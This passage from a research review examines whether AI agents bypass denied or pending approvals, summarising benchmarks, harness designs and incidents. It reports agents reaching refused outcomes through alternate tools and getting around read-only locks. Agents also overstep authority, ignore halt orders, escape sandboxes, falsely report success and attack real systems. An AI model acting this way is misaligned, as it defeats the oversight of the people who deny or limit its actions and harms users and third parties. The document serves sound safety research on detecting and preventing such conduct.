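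Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) also rewarded a model directly for asking questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, they removed essential details from software and database tasks, so that an agent could pass only by asking for them. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 for each useful question, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of missing details it had found. The model learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks, and training on either kind of task improved its performance on the other. They did not train a comparison model on task reward alone.

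*SpeakRL* (2025) reports that rewarding good clarifying questions, but not task completion, also raised task success. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), using reinforcement learning to train a model to ask questions raised its score on a writing task from 0.50 to 0.65, while training it to imitate example conversations lowered the score to 0.46. Imitation did work for the simpler decisions in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), where a model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a human. These results show that training can teach models to ask, but the answers helped the agents finish their tasks, and a denied approval would not.

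In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to varying how useful answers are during training. They replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. At 40%, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 41.2% of the τ²-bench tasks when trained with complete replies and 39.2% when trained with the damaged ones. On a set of booking tasks, instructions that made the agent ask five times as often after a damaged reply changed its success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

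Asking again therefore earned almost nothing, and according to the learning argument, an agent in that situation will ask less. But Bao and colleagues were studying task success, and their agents needed information from the user rather than permission.

Training on task reward does not always increase violations. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes coding models tested on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. On one such benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning on coding lowered the cheating rates of two models. On another, one model's rate stayed at 0.5% and the other's rose to 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training that rewarded cheating. Task reward may have little effect on violations where training offers few shortcuts that increase reward.

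Training can also make a model less sensitive to its instructions without teaching it any particular shortcut. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from recorded tasks and changed the instructions so that the recorded next action no longer fit. Qwen3-4B chose that action more often after reinforcement learning than before. An agent with this weakness might make a payment after approval was denied because the preceding steps usually led to one, even if skipping approval had never earned it extra reward.

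### A proposed test of how long good conduct lasts

Brennan and colleagues first rewarded small neural networks according to simulated human judgments, and then only for performing the task. They measured how long the networks kept following a learned rule of conduct during the second stage.

A network trained with REINFORCE on only its newest experience abandoned the rule completely after about 10 task-only examples of each situation. A network that also kept training on its full history still followed the rule after 21. GRPO normally trains on a model's latest attempts, so it more closely resembles the first network's training. But these networks received only two numbers as input, far less than a language model receives.

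Brennan and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a similar experiment with an open language model. It would use tasks that pair a goal with a rule of conduct. In one phase, reward would depend on human judgments of the model's actions, and in the other, only on whether it finished the task. The researchers would vary the order and length of the phases, and whether the model keeps practicing on earlier examples. They would measure how much task-only training it takes to produce the first violation, how much it takes to reverse the habit, and whether violations become more likely as the task becomes more valuable.

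## Tests of trained agents after a denial or while approval is pending

Most studies of how agents respond to refusals use models that have already been trained. Researchers put an agent in a situation where someone refuses its request, the environment blocks its action or an answer is slow to arrive, and record what the agent does next. These tests are cheaper than training runs and can also be run on commercial models whose training is not public. The share of runs in which agents bypass a refusal ranges from none to all, depending on the model, the wording of the refusal and what the user seems to want.

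### The same failure as a denial and as a fault

For their main experiment, Lian and colleagues wrote 43 scenarios about files, email, payments, cloud access, code and personal records. In each one, a user makes a request, the agent's first tool call fails, and a second tool can produce the same effect. One scenario involves a $48,500 payment that lacks a required second approver.

The researchers presented each failure as a denial by the harness, as a technical fault, or with no reason given. The denial always stated that the harness's policy had refused the call. The researchers also varied whether the second tool was missing, available without comment, or available with one sentence of recovery advice suggesting it if the first tool was unavailable.

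Nine low-cost models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot completed 23,056 runs. A script checked whether the agent used the second tool to produce the effect, which is the right response to a fault but a bypass after a denial. The table shows how often each model did this in the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests.

| Model | Denial, no advice | Fault, no advice | Denial with advice | Fault with advice |
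|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29% | 38% | 100% | 99% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 30% | 67% | 88% | 95% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 22% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| gpt-5-nano | 15% | 65% | 77% | 97% |
| gpt-6-luna | 19% | 53% | 75% | 94% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 3% | 17% | 72% | 95% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4% | 21% | 46% | 84% |
| kimi-k3 | 18% | 55% | 17% | 62% |
| deepseek-flash | 6% | 27% | 3% | 43% |

Without advice, every model used the second tool less often after a denial than after a fault, so the stated reason affected what the models did. When the message gave no reason, they behaved much as they did after a fault. Their default was therefore to look for a workaround.

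Seven of the nine models achieved the denied outcome in 46% to 100% of runs when the denial included one sentence of advice. gpt-6-luna still bypassed the denial in 83% of runs when the advice appeared in an unrelated tool's result, and in 76% when the message only named the second tool.

With the advice, the nine models together bypassed high-risk denials, such as a refusal to disable multi-factor authentication, more often than low-risk ones (62% versus 48%), although only three scenarios were low-risk. Eight further requests were improper in themselves, such as one to delete the user's own access log. The six OpenAI models still bypassed 40% to 80% of the denials of these requests.

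Kimi-k3 and deepseek-flash did not follow the advice after denials, but they recovered from fewer faults than the other models. No model combined a low bypass rate with a high recovery rate. Newer models were not consistently better. Kimi-k3 bypassed far fewer denials than the older kimi-k2.6, but gpt-6-luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test, bypassed more than gpt-5.6-luna.

These rates may not apply to the strongest models. The researchers also turned reasoning off in three of the nine models and scripted the conversation up to the failure. The script doesn't explain the main result, because when four of the models planned every step themselves, their bypass rates with advice were 91%, 77%, 55% and 13%, compared with 100%, 75%, 72% and 3% with the script.

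### Why a bypass looks like recovery

A denial reaches the model in the same form as a tool error, and only the wording differs. The same next step would finish the task in both cases, and recovery advice makes the model more likely to take it.

A grader can also fail to separate faults from refusals. Lian and colleagues describe a benchmark for recovery from tool failures, one of which is an access error. If the original tool stays blocked, an agent gets credit for switching to an equivalent one. That is correct if the access error is a fault, but if it means that someone has refused access, a developer who trained on this score would reward a bypass.

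The researchers collected 403 different denial messages from publicly available policy files for Gemini CLI and found that at least 62 suggested another way to continue. Most of these suggestions were harmless, such as editing a template instead of a file of secrets. But the message for one blocked deletion command suggested using the file manager instead, which could lead to the deletion the policy was meant to prevent.

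A rule that covers only one tool may also produce no denial. In the customer-list test, the harness blocked the file-moving tool but not the copying tool. In 15 of 20 runs, gpt-5.4-nano copied the list straight into the vendor's folder and so received no denial. Gpt-6-luna did the same in 6 runs. In another 10, it read a note explaining that the vendor collects files from that folder, and declined. Across both models, 9 runs produced a denial, and the list was not put in the vendor's folder in any of them.

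The agent's final message can also be misleading. Gpt-4o-mini reported success after all nine of its bypasses and never mentioned the denial or the policy. In one run, gpt-6-luna copied the list into the folder and then told the user that it could not put it there.

### Effect-level denial and denial memory

Lian and colleagues propose effect-level denial, under which no later call in a session may produce an effect that the harness has already denied, whichever tool the call uses. If the harness refuses to move a customer list into a vendor's folder, it must also refuse to copy the list there or write its contents into a new file.

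When the researchers extended the rule to every tool that could write to the vendor's folder, the list did not reach the folder in any of 60 runs. The agents were no more obedient than before; with the advice present, gpt-4o-mini still tried the copying tool in all ten runs, but the harness refused each attempt.

A denial memory applies the same idea without needing a complete list of tools. The harness records each effect it denies and refuses any later call that would produce it. The researchers compared this defense with others on four models, three of which had followed the advice in the main experiment. The table shows bypasses for the 24 high-risk scenarios and recoveries for the 35 ordinary ones.

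| Defense | Bypass after a denial | Recovery after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove advice from every failure | 18% | 34% |
| Remove advice from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Forbid reaching a denied result another way | 39% | 71% |
| Same rule, with recovery from faults allowed | 46% | 80% |
| Label the denial with its effect and scope | 44% | 77% |
| Second model reviews each call | 7% | 9% |
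| Denial memory | 0% | 81% |
| Denial memory, no advice in denials | 0% | 82% |

Removing the advice from denials prevented most bypasses and hardly affected recovery. In the remaining 18%, the agents found the other tool on their own. The two rules were instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a developer gives the model. Even when a rule explicitly prohibited bypassing denials, gpt-4o-mini bypassed 85% of high-risk ones.

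The reviewing model blocked 90% of the calls it checked after a denial and 88% of those it checked after a fault, even though its instructions allowed the agent to switch tools after a fault. It had to distinguish denials from faults using the same text the agent saw.

Denial memory scored zero by design, because the harness recognized each denied effect with the test's own scoring rule. A deployed harness would need its own way to recognize that two different calls have the same effect. With denial memory alone, the harness refused a later call in 61% of denial runs. When it also kept advice out of its denials, that share fell to 15%.

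### Coding agents and read-only files

In August 2026, researchers reported an experiment in which coding agents had to fix bugs while a file they needed to change was read-only. The agents were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. The eight main tasks came from FastAPI, a widely used web framework. In five of them, the faulty code was read-only. In the other three, the agent could edit the code, but a read-only test required the faulty behavior.

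The agents learned of the lock only when an attempt to edit the file failed. They could not make the failing test pass legitimately, so the researchers counted a run as a circumvention if the agent worked around the lock and the test then passed. The last two columns show the results on the locked-code tasks when the user added an instruction.

| Model | Code locked | Test locked | Code locked, told not to edit read-only files | Code locked, told to stop and report |
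|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 94% | 46% | 0% |

Two versions of the request told the agent to report the problem and stop. With these versions, the agents never circumvented the lock in 480 runs across the three models and both kinds of task. The agents could therefore recognize the lock and explain it to the user, but they usually did so only when the request told them to stop.

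Other changes in wording had less predictable effects. When the user pasted an error log and asked for a fix, GPT-5.4's rate of working around the lock fell from 99% to 10%, while the Claude models' rates barely changed. Results also varied between projects. On each of four tasks from a second project, every Claude model worked around the lock in at least 80% of runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 19 of 20 runs on one task and never on the other three.

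The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on passing tests taught the agents to treat anything that keeps a test from passing as an obstacle. This is a conjecture, since they did not compare models before and after such training. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the agents were following the user's request to make the test pass. The drop to zero fits both explanations, because stopping counts as success once the agents are asked to stop and report.

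The lower rates with a locked test are equally ambiguous. An agent in those tasks could fix the code and report that the test still failed, which corresponds to a higher reward S for stopping and reporting in the earlier formula. But an agent that was only trying to be helpful might also be more willing to stop if it had already fixed the bug.

Whether these agents did anything wrong is also debatable. The user had asked for the fix and said nothing about a lock. Most of the workarounds corrected the bug, though some only changed what a test checked. Files can be read-only by accident, and a user who had forgotten about the lock might be glad of the result. A failed write also resembles the unexplained failures in the previous experiment, after which agents usually tried another way.

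But the agent could not know whether the lock was an accident or someone else's deliberate decision, and it could have asked in one message. The rates are therefore good evidence that these agents worked around barriers without checking, but weaker evidence that they would override a person who had refused.

### Persistence after blocked actions

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 command-line tasks under several security policies. The strictest policy restricted network access to an approved list, made most system files read-only and removed administrator rights. As in the read-only test, the agents discovered each limit only when an action failed.

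The researchers had complete records of blocked actions for 2,051 attempts under the strictest policy. At least one action was blocked in 675 of them. Attempts that hit the network restriction hit it an average of 10.5 times, while attempts blocked for missing administrator rights were blocked for that reason an average of 1.4 times.

The agents rarely gave up quickly. On the 82 tasks that the researchers had shown to be solvable under the strictest policy, the share of attempts that failed after an unusually short time rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. The researchers read 200 restricted runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and traced nearly all of the extra cost to building substitutes for what the policy had blocked.

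This kind of persistence is often legitimate. If the policy blocks one download site, an agent that gets the same package from an approved site has not bypassed the policy. The short-failure figure also does not measure how often agents stopped and reported the problem, because an agent that tried for an hour before explaining it would count as a timeout or a wrong solution.

On tasks where the policy ruled out the standard solution, failed attempts contained 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful attempts. A task reward might therefore discourage agents from repeating a blocked action but still favor a different route that worked.

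### Tests where agents mostly stopped

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode on a task where a service refused the agent's request. The documentation described an older route, marked "do not use", that would have completed the task. Each agent worked in five small code repositories with no rules file, a file of security rules, or a neutral file of similar length.

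Of the 45 runs, 44 ended with the agent stopping and reporting the refusal: all 15 without a file, all 15 with the rules file and 14 of 15 with the neutral file. Agents attempted a bypass in two runs, both with OpenCode. In the run that didn't end with a report, OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, sent one request through the older route, and the service accepted it. In one of the runs without a file, OpenCode tried the same route, but a gate blocked the request and the agent then reported the refusal.

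The study can't show whether the rules file made a difference. Because of an error in the run script, the gate was active in the runs with no file and with the rules file, but not in those with the neutral file. The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 gated runs across this task and two others, and all 5 runs used OpenCode.

The large contrast with the read-only files has several possible causes. The "do not use" label made the prohibition explicit, whereas the read-only error didn't explain why the file was locked. Dhuri also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither test varied these factors one at a time.

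Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, found even fewer bypasses. They wrote 100 retail cases in which an agent proposes an action, such as canceling an order, and receives an approval or a refusal. GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled every case twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The software ran any call the model made, so a refused action would go ahead unless the model chose not to take it.

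The agents did not produce the refused effect in any of the 300 runs with a refusal. With 100 cases per model, each model's true rate of doing so could still be as high as 3.7%. The agents left 7 of the 300 approved actions unfinished, sometimes because they asked again about something already approved.

These refusals created little conflict, because when a person refuses a cancellation, the agent has no reason to think that anyone still wants it. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the user still wanted the result that the harness had refused, so stopping meant disappointing the user. Agents may respect a refusal much more readily when it shows what the user wants than when it blocks what the user wants.

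Deng and colleagues also show that a refused action can go ahead without the model deciding to do it. They tested public workflows for n8n, a tool that links software services into automatic sequences. In 4 of 59 comparable workflows, the action went ahead after a person chose "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer, and the fourth wrote "Approved" in the branch meant for rejections. Changing the model would not fix these errors, although a log of such a run would look like a bypass.

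The timing of a refusal may also matter. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested older models on servers that displayed a notice asking automated agents to leave. Four models that received the notice on connecting withdrew in 55% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. A fifth, Llama 3.3, mostly did not respond to it.

An order to halt mid-task worked less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 more commands on average. When the order appeared within a command's output, they never mentioned it in their final reports. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they always mentioned it but still finished the task, so failing to notice the order does not fully explain why they disobeyed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs, so even among older models, not all behaved this way.

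An agent may be less willing to stop when part of the work is done. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the notices shown on connection came with a single disk-space check, while the halt orders interrupted a longer health check.

### While approval is pending

Fewer tests cover pending approvals. Rupawalla audited nine banking tasks in which agents needed a simulated manager's approval before acting. Gemini 4 Argon lacked valid approval in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it carried out the action, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. The agent had no prior approval in 31 of these 41 failures, and the amount did not match the approved amount in the other ten.

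Gemini's failures include the $51,800 transfer described at the start, which it made while the new request was still pending. The same model waited in another attempt, so one run is weak evidence of how often it will wait. Rupawalla did not vary the length of the wait, so the results can't show whether longer delays lead to more early payments.

The harness determines what happens when a person doesn't answer an approval request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists three options: treat silence as a denial after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait indefinitely and send the person one reminder. Four of the five harnesses tested wait without a time limit, which avoids answering for the person but can stall the task.

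According to the same guide, if someone stops the agent while a request is open, the harness should withdraw the request and tell the model that nobody refused it. Otherwise, the model might mistake the interruption for a denial, much as it can mistake a denial for a fault.

An approval can also stop being valid before the agent uses it. Deng and colleagues tested this in a harness called Agno with a bank transfer approved on the condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went through in all four runs with each model. In another test, a new message withdrew an approved transfer, but Agno carried it out before the model had processed the message. Agno had kept the old approval active, so a more careful model could not have prevented that transfer.

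### Overstepping without a denial

Agents also exceed their authority when nobody has denied them permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts a reply from the user's account without the user's authorization. No access control blocked such actions.

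The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But it does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, because an agent may be more likely to ask when the limits of its authority are easy to see. The simulated user refused proposals that went too far, but the researchers did not report how often agents went ahead after such a refusal.

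*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent drafting an email might search a manager's mailbox even though it already had the details it needed. The models that completed at least 90% of tasks took unauthorized steps in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

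Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without an unauthorized step in 86% of the tasks the researchers examined. The rates of overstepping are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers normally ran each task eight times with two of the 13 models before keeping it, and required at least two of those runs to take one of the planned shortcuts.

Bypass rates are harder to interpret when agents also overstep without a denial. If an agent already exceeds its authority in a fifth of tasks, some unauthorized actions will follow denials even if the denials don't affect its behavior. To test whether denials cause bypasses, researchers need a comparison in which the same agent faces the same limit but nobody refuses its request.

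### What finished models cannot reveal

None of these tests can show that denials during training caused a bypass. For most of the commercial models, outsiders don't know whether training included an approval step, how often a reviewer refused, or whether an unauthorized action still earned reward, and the argument that agents learn to bypass approval depends on all three.

A model's habit of trying another route may come from human writing, as mentioned earlier, from practice with broken tools, or from training to satisfy the user. A model that stops may have been penalized for bypasses, or may have met so few denials in training that it had little reason to bypass them. The two Moonshot models had very different bypass rates even though they came from the same company, but the tests don't show which part of their training caused the difference.

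The session text also has a large effect by itself, as the sentence of recovery advice showed. But training may have determined how strongly the model responds to such a sentence, and a test of the finished model measures the combined effect of training and the session text.

Some agents may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. In development runs of the banking benchmark, Rupawalla found agents that speculated about the grader, including one that described an email as "likely planted". The rates measured in tests may therefore differ from those in real use.

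Shen's comparison of models before and after training comes closer to identifying a cause, but it concerned stated limits, not refusals. A researcher could help fill this gap by giving the paired test of denials and faults to two copies of one model, trained identically except that the reviewer usually approved one copy's requests and usually refused the other's.

Suppose that before training the model switches tools after 19% of denials and 53% of faults, as gpt-6-luna did without advice. If frequent refusals teach it to bypass approval, the rate after denials should rise much more in the copy whose reviewer usually refused than in the other copy. If the rate changed by the same amount in both copies, the task reward or the tasks themselves would be a more likely cause than the denials.

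## Evidence from deployed agents

The learning argument depends on reviewers often refusing requests or leaving them unanswered. Anthropic has published figures on how people answer permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, so readers can check how often real users refuse.

### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% without explaining the rise. Both articles promote an automated reviewer as a replacement for prompts, so the company had an interest in showing that people rarely refuse.

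These figures are evidence against the premise that approval is often denied or delayed in supervised use. If a user approves 97% of requests and answers at once, an expected penalty for skipping approval of just above 3% of the task reward is enough to make asking the better choice. An agent trained with such a user would also see few denials, so it would have little opportunity to learn that asking is a waste.

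Even with a low refusal rate, many long sessions can include a refusal. If each of 20 prompts has an independent 3% chance of being refused, the user refuses at least one in 46% of sessions. Real refusals probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower that share. Refusing one command also doesn't necessarily end the task.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a far higher rate than for commands. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, so the agent can't simply start editing after a rejection. Users also interrupt agents while they work, without refusing a prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users do this more often than new users, even though they approve more actions automatically.

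The high approval rate may reflect inattention as much as agreement. In an experiment described in the August announcement, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. A reviewer who approves almost anything rarely blocks the agent and does little to separate good actions from bad ones.

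Harm in a supervised session is weak evidence of a bypass, because the user may have approved the harmful action without reading it. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

The approval rate also covers only the prompts that users still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

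The rate also doesn't measure delay. The shares of approved and rejected prompts add up to 100%, with no category for unanswered prompts. Delay is probably the more common problem for supervised agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that under the default permissions a user can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent will keep asking for approval. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

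### Where software answers the request

Refusals are routine when nobody is present to approve an action. How Claude Code handles a request depends on its permission mode and on whether a user is present.

| How Claude Code is running | What happens when an action needs approval |
|---|---|
| Manual mode, user present | Claude Code stops and asks the user |
| Auto mode, user present | A classifier decides; after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the user takes over |
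| Auto mode, unattended | A classifier decides; at the same limit, the harness ends the run |
| "Don't ask" mode | The harness refuses at once |
| Permission checks skipped, unattended | Nearly everything runs; the harness refuses the few calls that would still cause a prompt |

Anthropic recommends "don't ask" mode for locked-down scripts. This mode denies every call outside the pre-approved list, except some that an installed extension may approve. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents, the harness in this mode never calls the function that could pass the request to a person.

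A background agent's requests can be refused automatically even while its user is at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how to give each subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for a side task, its own permission mode, including "don't ask". In that mode, the harness could refuse the subagent's requests while the user approves similar ones from the main agent.

The harness enforces these refusals, which makes them hard to ignore. Anthropic notes that written instructions to the model don't change what Claude Code allows. A refused call fails, so the agent can bypass the refusal only by finding another call that the rules don't cover. Developers can also block a whole tool, which hides it from the model. If they block only certain commands, the agent discovers the limit when it tries one and receives a denial, which could affect its learning.

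Auto mode refuses less often. Its classifier, a second language model, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. In a test by Anthropic on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The share of sessions with at least one block is higher, about 10% at the software company Gusto.

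After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without bypassing the block. It must then judge whether an alternative is safer or just produces the refused effect another way. Several models often missed this distinction in controlled tests. Mistaken blocks make the judgment harder, because when the classifier has refused a harmless action, the user might well want the agent to reach the same result another way.

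The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. An agent can therefore pass the approval step without the user's actual approval.

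Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding harnesses. OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses automated review. Its Codex harness combines fixed rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox. At the other extreme, the only controls in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, are limits on cost and number of steps.

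Some refusals come from settings that the user can't see. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes Codex Desktop users who gave the agent full access, set it never to ask for approval, and explicitly authorized it to delete certain files. The harness rejected the deletions as "blocked by policy", and the never-ask setting left no way to approve them. In another case, a user agreed to a review by another agent, but the harness rejected the review because the consent had come through a different task.

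An unanswered approval request can stall a task instead, since most of the harnesses compared earlier wait for an answer without a time limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore separates work that a person is watching from work that starts with nobody there, such as a scheduled job. Its design treats work as watched only if the message that started it is marked as typed by a person. This rule would not prevent a stall if that person then left.

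Reinforcement learning resembles unattended use more than supervised use, because developers can't have a person answer every approval request in thousands of training attempts. A training harness that automatically refused every request would create the low approval rate that the learning argument requires. But developers could also remove the approval step or simulate a cooperative user, and usage data from finished products can't show which of these a company chose.

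### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic's internal log of agent misconduct includes cases in which agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agents took initiative in ways the user did not intend.

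Two examples adapted from the log come closer to a bypass after a refusal. In one, an agent got an authentication error and searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. It may have taken the error for a technical fault, since an authentication error can mean either an expired token or a lack of permission. In the other, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent disabled this control by running the command again with an option that skips the check.

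The August announcement describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

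After the block, Claude found a safer way or consulted the user in all three cases. The examples show that agents can attempt unauthorized actions before anyone has refused a request. Anthropic chose them to illustrate the product, so they can't be used to estimate how often its agents accept a denial.

Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It observes that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around limits that nobody thought to write down. Denials are a less likely cause of agents bypassing these unwritten limits, because an agent can't have learned to avoid asking about a limit that nobody ever enforced.

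The most serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The company identified biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

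Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

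Claude Opus 4.7 was more sensitive to whether it had permission. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

No reviewer refused or ignored a request in these incidents. The incidents do show that some models will pursue a task even when this harms other people, a trait that could also lead an agent to override a denial. Opus 4.7's response to the added clues suggests that a clear lack of authorization can restrain a model that has overlooked other warning signs.

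Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning. It found examples in records of reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. The company takes this as a sign that the training tasks did not directly reward the behavior. It found no single root cause, but adding tasks designed to improve alignment reduced the behavior.

Developers seldom publish evidence like this about commercial models. This evidence counts against the idea that reward steadily taught the models to reason this way, but it covers biased reasoning, and a similar analysis of recklessness or bypassed approvals might give different results. Anthropic also reports renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior, so it evidently thinks some of its rewards contribute to the wider problem.

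### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analyzed 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. These posts described 6,623 separate failures.

| Type of failure | Number | Share of all failures |
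|---|---|---|
| Acting without needed confirmation | 276 | 4.2% |
| Circumventing or disabling a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asking when no confirmation was needed | 81 | 1.2% |
| Running on without progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |

Users therefore complained about missing requests more than three times as often as about needless ones, and far more about agents that kept running without making progress. The percentages are shares of the failures people described, so they don't show how often an agent fails to ask. The categories also don't record whether anyone had refused a request beforehand.

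Public complaints leave out most of the cases needed to calculate how often agents bypass denials. Suppose agents accept 990 of 1,000 denials and bypass the other ten, and users report five of the bypasses but none of the accepted denials. A researcher who had only those reports could not distinguish these agents from ones that bypass every denial.

Users' posts may overrepresent or underrepresent bypasses. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the severity of circumventing security controls at 4.24 out of 5 and that of needless asking at 1.93. People may be more inclined to post about failures they consider serious. But the surveyed users also expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice, so some bypasses could go unreported because nobody discovers them.

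In the survey, five of the 17 users asked about circumvented controls had experienced one. Across all 23 types of failure, a type's frequency rank on Reddit had almost no relation to the share of surveyed users who had experienced it. The language model that sorted the Reddit posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

Yan looked at fewer cases in more detail, reconstructing 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a user told Gemini CLI to leave recent files alone, show a list of old ones and then delete them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. A commenter pointed out that the instruction, which had no punctuation, could be misread, so the agent may have misunderstood the request to wait.

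Another case resembles the switch to a different tool after a failure. According to the user, Claude Code tried to move some folders, but the command failed because the destination was not empty. The agent then deleted the original folders, and the user lost five project directories. Earlier in the session, it had used a reversible move to the trash. Nobody had refused the attempt to move the folders, so this was a harmful recovery from a fault.

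No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 of the 30 episodes the user noticed only after damage had occurred. Yan chose episodes with enough detail to reconstruct, which favors incidents with visible consequences, so the collection is useful for finding out how approval can fail. In 17 of the episodes, a control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered.

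### Other reasons an agent may not ask

An agent may fail to wait for approval because the instruction to wait is no longer in its input. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until told. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On Yue's much larger real inbox, the agent began deleting mail and continued after Yue told it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end it.

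SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a secondary account of the incident, suggests that the software lost the rule when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. Harnesses often replace older parts of a conversation with a summary, which can omit a rule. To prevent this, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends reloading rules from their original source after each summary.

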